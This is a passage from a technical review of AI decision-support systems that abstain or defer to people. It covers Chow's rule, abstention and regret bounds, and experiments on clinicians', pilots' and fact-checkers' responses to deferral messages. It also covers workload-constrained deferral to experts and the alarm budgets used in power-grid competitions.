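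Abstaining scores the average of the two treatments' outcomes, as a coin toss would, plus a bonus *p*. If 75% of patients recover on B and 70% on A, B is 2.5 points above the average, so abstaining scores higher than B with a bonus of 3 points but not with a bonus of 1. In general, abstaining scores higher than recommending the better treatment when the two differ by less than 2*p*. The bonus is equivalent to setting the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule slightly below the expected loss from a coin toss.

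The method's regret is the gap between its score and that of the best policy in the family that never abstains. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

(*d* log(*n*/*d*) + log(1/δ)) ÷ (*p* *n* κ²).

*n* is the number of records, *d* measures how complex the family of policies is, and κ is the lowest probability any kind of patient had of getting either treatment. Without a bonus, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so 100 times as many records make it about 10 times smaller, compared with nearly 100 times smaller with the bonus.

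This faster rate applies only if the bonus is a real gain. If the person who takes over does no better than a coin toss, only the slower rate applies. The theorem also requires independent records, no hidden confounding, and either known propensities or sufficiently accurate estimates of both propensities and outcomes. It covers only two treatments, so it doesn't apply to doses.

If overlap (κ) falls from 50% to 5%, the bound becomes 100 times larger, and at zero there is no bound. The method can abstain on 68-year-olds, for whom the two drugs give similar results, but it offers no guarantee for the over-80s who never took B, so a designer would have to identify and exclude them first.

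Sawarni and colleagues also use the method to update an existing policy cautiously. They replace each abstention with whatever the existing policy would do, and adopt the combined policy only if fresh data show with high confidence that it is better. In simulations, this wrongly replaced the existing policy at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 500 or fewer records, testing the policy that looked best worked better. With 1,000 or more, their method found larger improvements, and found them more often.

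*Treatment Responder Classification with Abstention* introduces TRECA, a 2026 method meant to identify responders, people who would do well with a treatment and badly without it. It learns one rule for classifying patients and another for abstaining on those it is most likely to misclassify, up to a set limit. It uses conditional value at risk, the average risk among the worst share of cases. Suppose the expected number of misclassifications among 100 patients is 12, and the method can abstain on 10 patients. If the 10 riskiest have an average misclassification risk of 40%, they account for 4 of the 12. Abstaining on them leaves 8 expected misclassifications among 90 patients, or about 9%.

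No record can confirm that someone is a responder, because that requires knowing their outcome both with and without treatment. The usual workaround is to assume monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never turns a good outcome into a bad one. Under that assumption, if treatment raises recovery from 70% to 75%, exactly 5% of patients are responders. Without it, the treatment might help 30% and harm 25%. TRECA has extensions for cases where monotonicity fails or there is hidden confounding. Experiments on two real datasets showed low regret with limited abstention.

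### Errors with no lower limit

In the control-room examples, no error counted as a loss of more than 10. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a system that learns by acting, where a single error can be arbitrarily bad. In each round, the system sees a case and either commits to following a policy it already has or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0, while committing scores at most 1 and has no minimum score.

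Advising an action is a bandit problem, in which a system learns only the result of the option it picks. Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option. Liaw and Plaut proved that if extreme cases are common enough, committing rather than abstaining even once, without checking how unfamiliar the case is, can make the expected loss infinite. Their algorithm therefore always abstains outside a trusted region around the cases where the policy is known to work. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is about 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. Inside the region, the algorithm divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show with high confidence that committing there is harmful.

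Within the region, the algorithm therefore commits when it is uncertain. Abstaining would not show what committing would have scored, so the algorithm could never learn where its policy works.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, under these conditions:

- Similar cases have similar scores. The score from committing can change by at most *L* for each unit of distance, and the designer knows *L*. If *L* is 1, a case 6.9 units from the centre can't score below −6.9, which is why trying things inside the region is tolerable.
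- The cases are independent draws from one unchanging source.
- Abstaining is always safe.

The guarantee is also useful only when there are few inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the main part of the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds with two inputs and about four million times as many with 20.

A power grid violates the first condition when a line disconnects at its limit, because a tiny increase in load then causes a sudden, large loss. Friday's flood violates the second condition. Liaw and Plaut also proved that if every case is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can learn where committing would help, so the system must keep abstaining.

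### Sequences of decisions

Many recommendations are one step in a longer plan. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments every four hours for two days, which makes 12 decisions. If each past choice was equally likely to go either way, only about one patient in 4,096 followed any particular plan from start to finish. So even with perfect overlap at every step, the data may include almost no patients who followed the whole plan.

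Early advice also changes which cases come later. If an advisor recommends an unusual first switch, the grid may enter a configuration that operators have never used. The advisor may then have to abstain on the second step, leaving the operator in an unfamiliar situation that the advisor helped create. It would be better to check before the first step whether the data support the likely next steps.

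Some actions can't be undone, but Liaw and Plaut point out that most theory on sequential decisions assumes either that the environment resets regularly or that the system can get from any state to any other. Neither assumption holds for a blackout or a death. Their model handles only single decisions, and they suggest studying inescapable "trap" states in future work.

### When the default is dangerous

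Nearly all of these methods treat abstaining as harmless or nearly so. Liaw and Plaut give it a score of 0, Sawarni and colleagues make it slightly better than a coin toss, and Jesson and colleagues don't count a withheld recommendation as an error in their tests. Ben-Michael and colleagues fall back on the existing rule, which guarantees only that things don't get worse.

Caution doesn't help when there is no safe option. Liaw and Plaut describe a problem known as "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad, so a system that can't tell which is which can only guess.

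Suppose that on Friday the line is already overloaded and has a 90% chance of disconnecting if nobody acts, at a loss of 10. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 9, while splitting B has an unknown expected loss between 0 and 10. Choosing the action with the best worst case means doing nothing, because 9 is less than 10. This is a strange kind of caution, since it accepts a 90% chance of disconnection to avoid an expected loss that might be slightly higher. Minimising the largest possible regret instead favours splitting B, because doing nothing could turn out 9 worse than splitting B, whereas splitting B could turn out only 1 worse than doing nothing.

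The two approaches agree if the operator has a third option with a known, moderate loss. Suppose cutting power to one district would certainly relieve the line, at a loss of 4. Its worst-case loss is 4, compared with 9 and 10 for the others. Its largest possible regret is also 4, compared with 9 for doing nothing and 6 for splitting B. A grid company should therefore prepare a fallback like this for emergencies before it relies on an advisor that can abstain. The advisor could then show the fallback alongside "no recommendation", so that the operator isn't left with only a guess or inaction.

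## How do people decide when the advisor gives no recommendation?

The earlier cost tables assumed that when the advisor abstains, the operator is right as often as with no advisor. Designers often assume the same. They collect decisions that people and a model made separately, then calculate how accurate the two would be if the model answered some cases and people answered the rest. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, point out that having no AI differs from being told that an AI has withheld its output. People may infer something from that message, and it may change how they treat the next recommendation.

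### Why people follow doubtful advice

The main reason to withhold a doubtful recommendation is automation bias. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) measured its effect on ambiguous cases. Participants read phrases that shoppers had written about a laptop or a jacket, and labelled each phrase with the product it was about. Ten phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A fictitious program suggested labels and was always right on the clear phrases. On the ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct labels, another wrong labels and a third no labels.

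The 108 participants chose the right label for ambiguous phrases 76% of the time with right suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, while right ones raised it by 7, though that gain was not statistically significant. If these differences hold when right and wrong suggestions are mixed, the program should suggest labels for ambiguous phrases only if at least 79% of its suggestions would be right. For users who followed every suggestion, 69% would be enough, because that is their accuracy without suggestions.

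About half of the participants who saw suggestions on the ambiguous phrases said the suggestions had not influenced them, including 56% of those who saw wrong ones. Asking people to be careful with doubtful advice may therefore achieve little.

Professional experience doesn't prevent automation bias either. In the airline study by Zhang and colleagues, 32 pilots made diversion decisions during simulated flights. In one scenario the destination airport closed, and the tool's first recommendation was Hanover. Traffic there was already heavy, but the tool did not account for it. Six of the eight pilots who saw recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support.

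Removing the recommendation did not fully solve the problem. Another eight pilots saw only highlighted problems at each airport, and four of them made the same mistake, though with groups this small, the difference from the pilots without AI could be chance. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good alternative. Pilots considered the wetness harmless, but some found the red hard to ignore.

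### Hidden predictions and missed diagnoses

Jabbour and colleagues tested directly whether people decide as if no AI existed. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to each assess nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patient records. Pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease) could each be a cause, alone or together, so the clinicians judged each condition separately and then chose treatments.

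All the clinicians began with three cases without AI. In the next six, 125 of them saw every prediction from a model. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers had chosen to hide. Those were 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and the model was right on only about 10% of them. These are the results for the judgements that the 28 predictions concerned:

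| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Showing clinicians the AI's bad predictions significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy. When the researchers hid those predictions, accuracy was only two points lower than without AI, and the difference was not significant. Judged by accuracy alone, clinicians decided almost as if they had no AI.

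But they made different errors. Compared with having no AI, clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 18% more of the conditions that were present (46% instead of 39%), though this increase was not statistically significant. They also missed 35% more of the treatments that patients needed, which was a significant increase, and diagnosed fewer conditions that were absent. Clinicians thus became more inclined to conclude that a patient did not have the condition.

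This can do harm even if the number of errors stays the same. On these figures, clinicians seeing 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it would miss 39 cases and raise 27 false alarms without AI, and would miss 46 and raise 21 after a deferral. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier sepsis example, total harm rises from 222 to 251. Showing the bad predictions would be slightly worse, at 263. The estimates all have wide margins of error, so these totals illustrate the trade-off but don't establish its size.

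Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. Before they could continue, they had to confirm in a test question that it meant no such thing, but some may still have read it that way.
- The model's predictions for the patient's other conditions stayed on the screen, and may have made those conditions come to mind more easily.
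- Clinicians rated cases with deferrals as slightly harder, and may have switched to slower, more analytical thinking. Some research links this to more diagnostic errors.

Slower thinking would not by itself explain why clinicians made more misses but fewer false alarms. The other two explanations would.

The study probably overstates how much hiding predictions helps, because the researchers chose which ones to hide by checking them against the true diagnoses, which no real system could do. If a system could identify a group of its yes-or-no predictions that was right only 10% of the time, it could reverse them all and be right 90% of the time. A real system would hide many good predictions along with the bad ones. Also, the cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference between them and the cases with AI.

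Clinicians still used the model's predictions when it deferred on other cases. Everyone with AI saw predictions for 107 of the cases, and 91% of those predictions were correct. On these cases, clinicians were right 86% of the time if the model sometimes deferred on others and 85% if it never did. Without AI, they were right 80% of the time.

### Telling people that the AI deferred

An abstention message can reveal that the model deferred, what it would have predicted, or both. Bondi and colleagues tested each combination on 198 people. Each person looked for animals in 80 of the Serengeti photographs on which the model had deferred, 20 for each type of message. The researchers chose photographs so that the model's hidden prediction was right on exactly half of them. Participants' accuracy was as follows (the two approximate figures follow from averages in the paper):

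| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, while showing them its prediction lowered it. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder once they knew a photograph was difficult, but did not measure how long people took.

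Predictions did more harm than good because people tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the model. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on 66% of the photographs that the model classified correctly, but on only 51% of those it got wrong. A correct prediction could therefore improve only about a third of answers, while a wrong one could worsen about half. In both groups, the prediction changed roughly one in six of the answers it could have changed, raising accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowering it by 8.7 where the model was wrong. People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure of their own answer.

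At those rates, showing predictions would neither help nor harm if the model were right on 63% of the photographs it deferred on. It was right on 58% of them in the full test collection, so showing its predictions in practice would probably do slight harm.

The message about deferral improved accuracy here but not among the clinicians, possibly because participants answered only one question about each photograph, so no other predictions on the screen drew attention away from it. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact results to hold for other data, other uses of AI or more expert users. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but two people are too few to show whether experts in general would.

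### What happens to later advice

Abstaining can also affect how people respond to the advisor's next recommendation. Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when it judged its input to be useful, and saw "No advice available." for two of the middle four decisions, picked at random.

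Both groups received advice on the last two tasks. Each task had two good options, and the AI always recommended one that the participant had not chosen. The advice was therefore equally sound in both groups, and the researchers could measure how often people took it.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, those who always received advice accepted 38.2% of it, while those who had experienced abstention accepted 53.3%. Among the other 340 people, acceptance was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% after abstention. The difference between the two groups' responses to abstention was statistically significant, but the drop among the less confident group was not. People's responses to abstention varied with how skilled they believed they were, but their actual accuracy did not predict those responses.

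Among self-rated experts, the difference between the groups came mostly from a drop in acceptance in the group that always had advice. When their first choice was wrong, experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention (61% and 57%). Afterwards, acceptance was 67% in the group that had experienced abstention and 41% in the group that always had advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to cognitive burden. Confident people already have an answer, so each recommendation means extra work deciding whether to abandon it. Over many decisions this becomes tiring, as it does with frequent alerts, and they start to dismiss the advice. An abstention spares them that work, but it doesn't reduce the burden on less confident people, who were relying on the advice to make the decision easier. Participants' ratings fit this account. On a five-point scale, experts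 rated the burden at 2.6 with constant advice and 2.1 with abstention, while the others rated it at 2.8 either way.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. In the researchers' statistical model, lower burden accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased among experts. Participants rated the burden after the last task, so their experience of accepting or rejecting advice could have influenced the rating. Another possible explanation is that the AI disagreed more often with the group that received constant advice, and this irritated them. The researchers found no sign of this, but that group included only 55 experts.

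Across all participants, withholding good advice at random also lowered accuracy at first and did not raise it later. On the four tasks that included the two abstentions, participants' final answers were right 83% of the time, compared with 91% in the group that always received advice. On the last two tasks, the groups were almost equal, at 86% and 87%. An advisor that withheld mostly bad advice would reduce accuracy less.

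### Hiding or showing an uncertain prediction

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that people should see the AI's prediction even when it is uncertain. Participants in their experiments judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web. After each judgement, they saw the right answer.

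In the first experiment, with 1,501 people, the researchers measured how accurately people judged statements at each level of the AI's estimate. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added information that the AI lacked. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The researchers concluded that the AI should decide statements in those two ranges and pass the rest to people, along with its estimate.

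The argument for showing the AI's estimate depends on how people's accuracy varies with it. Suppose the AI gives half of a group of statements a 40% chance of being true and the other half 60%. If people see these figures, their overall accuracy is the average of their accuracy at 40% and at 60%. If they learn only that half of the group is true, their accuracy is the same as at 50%. Showing the figures is therefore better if accuracy is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends at an increasing rate. Measured accuracy followed roughly this pattern but was almost flat in the middle, so the expected gain from showing uncertain estimates was tiny.

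A second experiment compared five policies:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every statement | No AI estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide every statement | The exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide every statement | One of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
| AI decides the confident cases | No estimate on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases | The exact estimate on the rest | 74.9% |

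The last two policies did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.44). The policy that is best in theory shows uncertain estimates, but hiding them worked about as well.

An advisor cannot decide cases itself, so the policy with three rough estimates comes closest to abstaining. It showed people 24%, 57% or 81%, and used 57% for every statement that the AI placed between 40% and 68%. People saw a fairly clear recommendation when the AI was confident and something close to "can't tell" otherwise. They were as accurate as people who saw every exact figure. Hiding all the estimates, including the confident ones, lowered accuracy by more than three points.

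#### Why the studies differ

The form of the prediction may explain much of the disagreement with Bondi and colleagues. The fact-checkers saw a probability and had learned beforehand that it was calibrated. Bondi's participants saw a definite statement that an animal was or was not present, and telling them that the model had also deferred did not remove the harm. The model was right on half of the photographs in that experiment, so a calibrated display would have shown about 50%, which favours neither answer.

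For the clinicians, the quality of the predictions matters more. They saw scores from 0 to 100 rather than plain labels, but the researchers had selected predictions that were right only 10% of the time. These were not the calibrated estimates that Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing.

The fact-checkers were also better able to catch the AI's errors. They could search the web, while the AI could not, and their unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with its estimates. The people looking for animals had the same photograph as the model and tended to make the same mistakes.

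Users can rely on an AI too little as well as too much. The fact-checkers relied on it too little, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Showing more of the AI's information is less risky with such users than with people who follow the AI too readily.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. How much effort people make could also matter. Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. Agarwal and colleagues found that this did little harm, but they note that hiding some predictions could improve accuracy if seeing them made people reduce their effort much more.

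The value of leaving cases to people also depends on the model. The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy would still leave some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### What the message should say

These results suggest that the advisor should give different messages in ambiguous and novel cases. In Wednesday's ambiguous case, showing that B and C are about equally likely to be right should do little harm, because it doesn't push the operator towards either action. In Friday's novel case, the advisor should hide the unsupported 94% and the action, "split B". A warning beside them would probably not be enough, since people in the wildlife study were less accurate when they saw a prediction, even with a notice that the model had deferred.

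Wednesday's message could read, "The advisor has no recommendation. On similar evenings, B and C were each right about half the time. B is right if the wind rises, and C is right if it drops." Friday's could read, "The advisor has no recommendation because power is flowing through the region in reverse, and it has no data on such days. The lack of a recommendation does not mean that the grid is safe."

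The last sentence addresses the clinicians' tendency to treat a deferral as good news. They missed more treatments even though they had confirmed the meaning of the message before their first case with AI. A reminder at the moment of decision may work better than an explanation in training, although nobody has compared the two. If an advisor covers several conditions and abstains on one, the message should name that condition and ask the user to assess it separately, as in "Heart failure: not assessed. Please check." This would counteract the influence of the predictions still on the screen. The message should be in a neutral colour, because green could suggest that all is well, and the pilots' experience shows that red can distract people from more important facts.

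Giving a reason for declining is sensible, but its effect is also untested. The deferral messages in these experiments were short and gave no case-specific reason. Wolczynski and colleagues explained in advance why their AI would sometimes give no recommendation, and refined that explanation in tests with 360 people. Their results may not apply to an advisor that abstains without explanation.

Those researchers suggest letting an advisor abstain with confident, experienced users and giving steady advice to people who depend on it. But when the clinicians saw bad predictions, accuracy fell from 72% to 51% among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and from 65% to 59% among physicians, who have longer training. The study was too small to test this difference, but the people who most want advice may also be the ones bad advice harms most, which is a reason for caution about giving them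 steady advice.

For such users, other help, such as the relevant readings or the next check to make, may be better than a doubtful recommendation. After a simulated engine failure, pilots who saw only highlighted problems at each airport decided 99 seconds faster on average than pilots without AI. But the Hanover decisions showed that this kind of help can also mislead. A hospital or grid company should therefore compare any new message with having no advisor. It should also count misses and false alarms separately, because in the clinicians' study, overall diagnostic accuracy looked almost normal while patients were missing out on treatment.

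## Where should the threshold sit when operators' attention is limited?

Chow's rule is applied to each case separately, so it can require more work than control room operators have time for. Suppose the grid company also runs an autopilot version of the advisor, which acts on its own when its confidence is above the threshold and refers the other cases to the operator. It refers 300 of the 1,000 replayed cases at a threshold of 80% and 500 at 90%, and each referral adds to the operator's work.

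When an advisor's threshold rises from 80% to 90%, the operator gets 200 fewer messages but has 200 more cases to decide without help. Suppose studying a case takes 10 minutes and reading a recommendation takes two. Some operators read the recommendation instead of studying the case, while others study every case first. These are the total minutes for 1,000 cases:

| Threshold | Autopilot | Advisor, read instead of studying | Advisor, read after studying |
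|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 2,800 | 11,800 |
| 80% | 3,000 | 4,400 | 11,400 |
| 90% | 5,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 |

When the advisor abstains more often, operators save time only in the last column, and not much. A company that wants to save its operators time by withholding advice should first find out how they use that advice.

### A price for each minute

For the autopilot, let *g* be the number of errors that referring a case would avoid on average, and *m* the minutes it would take. The company wants to avoid as many errors as possible within a fixed number of minutes. It can do this by setting a price λ for each minute and referring a case only when

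*g* ÷ *m* > λ.

The autopilot refers a case if doing so would avoid more than λ errors per minute of the operator's time. When λ is zero, it refers every case that the operator would handle better. If those cases take too long, the company raises λ until the referrals fit. When they fill the available time exactly, no other selection can avoid more errors, because any swap would replace minutes that avoid more than λ errors each with minutes that avoid fewer.

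Suppose the operator is right 95% of the time and has time for 100 of the 1,000 cases, at 10 minutes each:

| Autopilot's confidence | Cases | Errors if the autopilot decides | Errors if the operator decides | Errors avoided per referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 60–80% | 200 | 60 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 30 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Above 90% | 500 | 20 | 25 | −0.01 |

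With unlimited time, the autopilot should refer the first three groups, or 500 cases. If referrals must prevent slightly more than 0.10 errors per case, this drops to 300 cases, and if they must prevent slightly more than 0.25, it drops to 100. The threshold therefore falls from 90% to 60%. Referring those 100 cases reduces total errors from 160 to 115, compared with 149 if the autopilot referred 100 cases at random.

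If operators had time for another 200 cases, they would avoid 50 more errors, or one for every four extra cases. This rate measures the value of adding staff.

Ranking by confidence works here only because every case takes equally long. Suppose the cases below 60% take 20 minutes each, because the operator has to ring the weather service, and those between 60% and 80% take five. In the same 1,000 minutes, the operator could review 50 of the slow cases and avoid about 22 errors, or review all 200 quick cases and avoid 50. The autopilot should then refer the quick cases and decide the slow ones itself, even though it is least sure of those.

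Novel cases don't fit this scheme, because nobody can estimate *g* for Friday's flood. The company could reserve some time for them, but the novelty detector's 50 or so false alarms alone would take up half the operator's time.

### Teams with different skills and hours

Analysts in a fraud department differ in their strengths and working hours. Assigning each case to the best person available can use up the strongest analyst's time on cases a colleague could handle almost as well. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of card frauds and 90% of account takeovers, while Ben is right on 90% and 60%, and each has time for one more case. If a card fraud arrives first and goes to Ana, the takeover that follows goes to Ben, and they make 0.45 errors on average across the two cases. Giving the card fraud to Ben and the takeover to Ana reduces that to 0.20.

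*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that makes such assignments for a whole batch at once. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. An optimiser then finds the assignment with the lowest expected loss within everyone's workload limits. The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is usually all a company has.

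Managers enter the limits when they use the system, so a change of shift requires no retraining. Alves and colleagues also argue against training the fraud model to concentrate on the cases it will keep, as some methods do. If half the team is ill, such a model has to decide cases it never learned to handle.

In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the system lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% and did at least as well as the alternatives in every scenario. The simulated analysts' mistakes depended on the features of the case, which is more realistic than random mistakes, but real analysts may be harder to predict.

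A new team has no records from which to estimate anyone's skill. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study a system that learns who is good at what while it assigns the work. They prove that if each agent (a person or a model) must receive a fixed share of cases, the best policy gives case *x* to the agent with the highest value of

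μ_a(*x*) − λ_a,

where μ_a(*x*) is the agent's chance of being right and λ_a is a price for that agent's time. If a specialist is right 95% of the time and has a price of 0.20, a model with a price of zero should keep any case on which its own chance is above 75%.

The system sets each agent's price using a counter that rises when the agent receives a case and falls when it doesn't. In the experiments, the price was half the counter. For a person with a 10% share, each referral raises the price by 0.45 and each case sent elsewhere lowers it by 0.05, so a burst of referrals makes the next one harder to justify.

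Wu and colleagues tested this method on tables, text and images, including a test that paired one person with an image classifier. On every dataset, the method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. On medical images, two models from different hospitals each took half of the cases from a third hospital, with an overall error rate of about 23%. An optimistic benchmark, which learned from all the test data and had no limits on shares, reached 16%. Part of the gap arises because the method has to learn while it is assigning cases.

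Waiting to assign 100 cases together improved results slightly on one dataset. A fraud team reviewing yesterday's payments could wait, but a control room with an overloaded line could not. The experiments assumed that the right answer arrives immediately after each decision, whereas a fraud team may wait weeks for a customer to dispute a payment.

### When referrals form a queue

A daily limit ignores when the cases arrive. Ten referrals spread over a shift may be manageable, while ten in five minutes would leave most of them waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a language model that either answers a query or sends it to a queue for experts. The best policy is to defer when the model's chance of being right is below

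1 − (marginal cost of deferring ÷ cost of an error).

This is Chow's rule with a penalty for abstaining that changes with the queue. The penalty accounts for the expert's time, the wait for this query and the delay to later ones.

In their experiments, an error costs 1, an expert review costs 0.25 and each waiting query costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a query in each round. The threshold is easiest to calculate for the last query of the day, which cannot delay any others:

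| Queries already waiting | Expected wait, in rounds | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 69% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 52% |
| 4 | 13.3 | 35% |
| 7 | 21.9 | 9% |

Under the model's penalties, when seven queries are waiting, the system should send out an answer that has only a 10% chance of being right, which would be alarming in a hospital. The model can only answer or queue the case for a specialist, but an advisor can also say "no recommendation" without adding to anyone's queue. When specialists are busy, that may be better than a bad answer or a long wait.

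The system also has to estimate how accurate the language model is, and it gets the right answer only for queries that an expert has reviewed. If a few early reviews make the model look reliable at some confidence level when it isn't, the system stops deferring those queries and gets no further reviews to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by using the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. The system then defers more at first and less as reviews accumulate, though a long queue still reduces deferral.

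The tests used two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions, with the agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 samples agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On those questions, a policy that took the score at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. On mathematics, where the score was more informative, the same policy was competitive with the main learning method.

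A system that used only its current best estimates did badly in this study, but it matched deliberate exploration in Wu and colleagues' study. This is probably because their fixed shares guarantee every agent a steady supply of cases, so the system corrects wrong early estimates. A company that sets only a maximum number of referrals should therefore also send some cases the system is confident about for review. Both studies are simplified, and Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, however long their queue.

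### The power-network competition

In the grid competition that Marot and colleagues ran in 2021, the limit applied to alarms. Software agents operated a simulated grid of 36 substations for 24 separate weeks. An automated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. An agent that doubted its own actions could raise an alarm, under these rules:

- Each alarm used one unit of an attention budget, which refilled at 1.5 units a day and never exceeded three.
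- An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, enough for an operator to study the problem.
- The agent had to name one of three regions, and naming the wrong one lowered the score by a third.
- A week without a blackout scored 100 points, a blackout after a valid alarm up to 100, and a blackout without one −200.

Alarms made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

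The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts and sent 0.63 alarms a day. The runner-up gave one before four of its eight and sent 0.78 a day. A difference of one blackout is too small to show that the winner's alarms were better, but the winner did at least as well with fewer alarms. Both agents often named the wrong region. The fifth-placed agent had a negative alarm score.

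Six of the seven missed blackouts were unrelated to the budget. In those six, the last alarm came 10 minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. This often happened right after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line, which left little time for any warning.

The seventh was a failure to ration alarms. In one January week, the runner-up used up its alarm budget 75 minutes before a blackout. The winner got past the same point with a sequence of four actions. When it failed near the end of the week, it had saved enough budget to give 20 minutes' warning.

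Both agents sent far fewer alarms than the 1.5 a day that the budget could sustain. The runner-up still ran short because problems come in bursts. It had less than one unit of its alarm budget left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. The winner looked up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted to most overloads as they appeared.

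The rules set no direct penalty for an unnecessary alarm, so its only drawback was the risk of having no alarms left later. That risk is low when the budget is full, because further refills go to waste, and high when one unit remains. An agent should therefore raise an alarm on a slight suspicion when it has three units, but only on a strong suspicion when it has one. Marot and colleagues criticise both agents for taking too little account of their remaining budget.

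#### Simple alarms and capable agents

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever one line was out and another was overloaded. They paired it with an agent that never acted and with one that simulated many possible actions and chose the best. Neither agent completed any of the 24 month-long scenarios. The rule gave successful alarms in 14 of them for the passive agent but only 10 for the agent that simulated actions.

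With a passive agent, an overload usually does lead to a blackout. A capable agent resolves many overloads itself, so the rule uses the budget on problems that are about to disappear. Its remaining failures also have less obvious causes. An improved rule, which simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, raised the scores to 21 and 13, but the capable agent again gained less. An alarm needs to predict when the agent will fail, and grid stress is a poor predictor of this once the agent handles stress well.

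No human operators took part in the competition, and the organisers assumed the budget's size and refill rate. The competition therefore tested whether software can ration alarms, but it provides no evidence that this rationing suits people.

#### Later editions

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that the 2022 edition focused on renewable energy. Warnings returned in 2023, when RTE, the French grid operator, organised a competition with the Paris region on a grid of 118 substations. Agents had to raise an alert if they expected to be unable to handle the loss of a line within the next hour (Artelys, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network*, 2024).

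RTE (2023) gave alerts 25% of the total score, enough to decide the result. Artelys, an optimisation company, reports that its agent came first with 64.96 points, ahead of 64.11 for the next. Its alert score was 61 out of 100, compared with 49 and 47 for its closest rivals. Without alerts, the second agent would have won by about three points. (Van der Sar and colleagues list Artelys second, possibly because they treat this contest and TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023) as one.)

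The competition software includes a training reward that puts a direct price on unnecessary alerts. In RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, the default points after the opponent attacks a line are:

| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | −1 | 2 |
| No alert | 1 | −10 |

If *p* is the chance that an attack would cause a blackout, an alert earns 3*p* − 1 points on average and silence earns 1 − 11*p*. The agent should therefore send an alert when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. The official score used a related measure, so its threshold may have differed.

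During a long storm, the chance of a blackout might stay above 14% for hours, and a fixed threshold would allow an alert at every step. A budget prevents this but may run out before the worst moment. A control room could combine the two by raising the threshold as the operator's recent messages accumulate, much as Wu and colleagues do with their counters.

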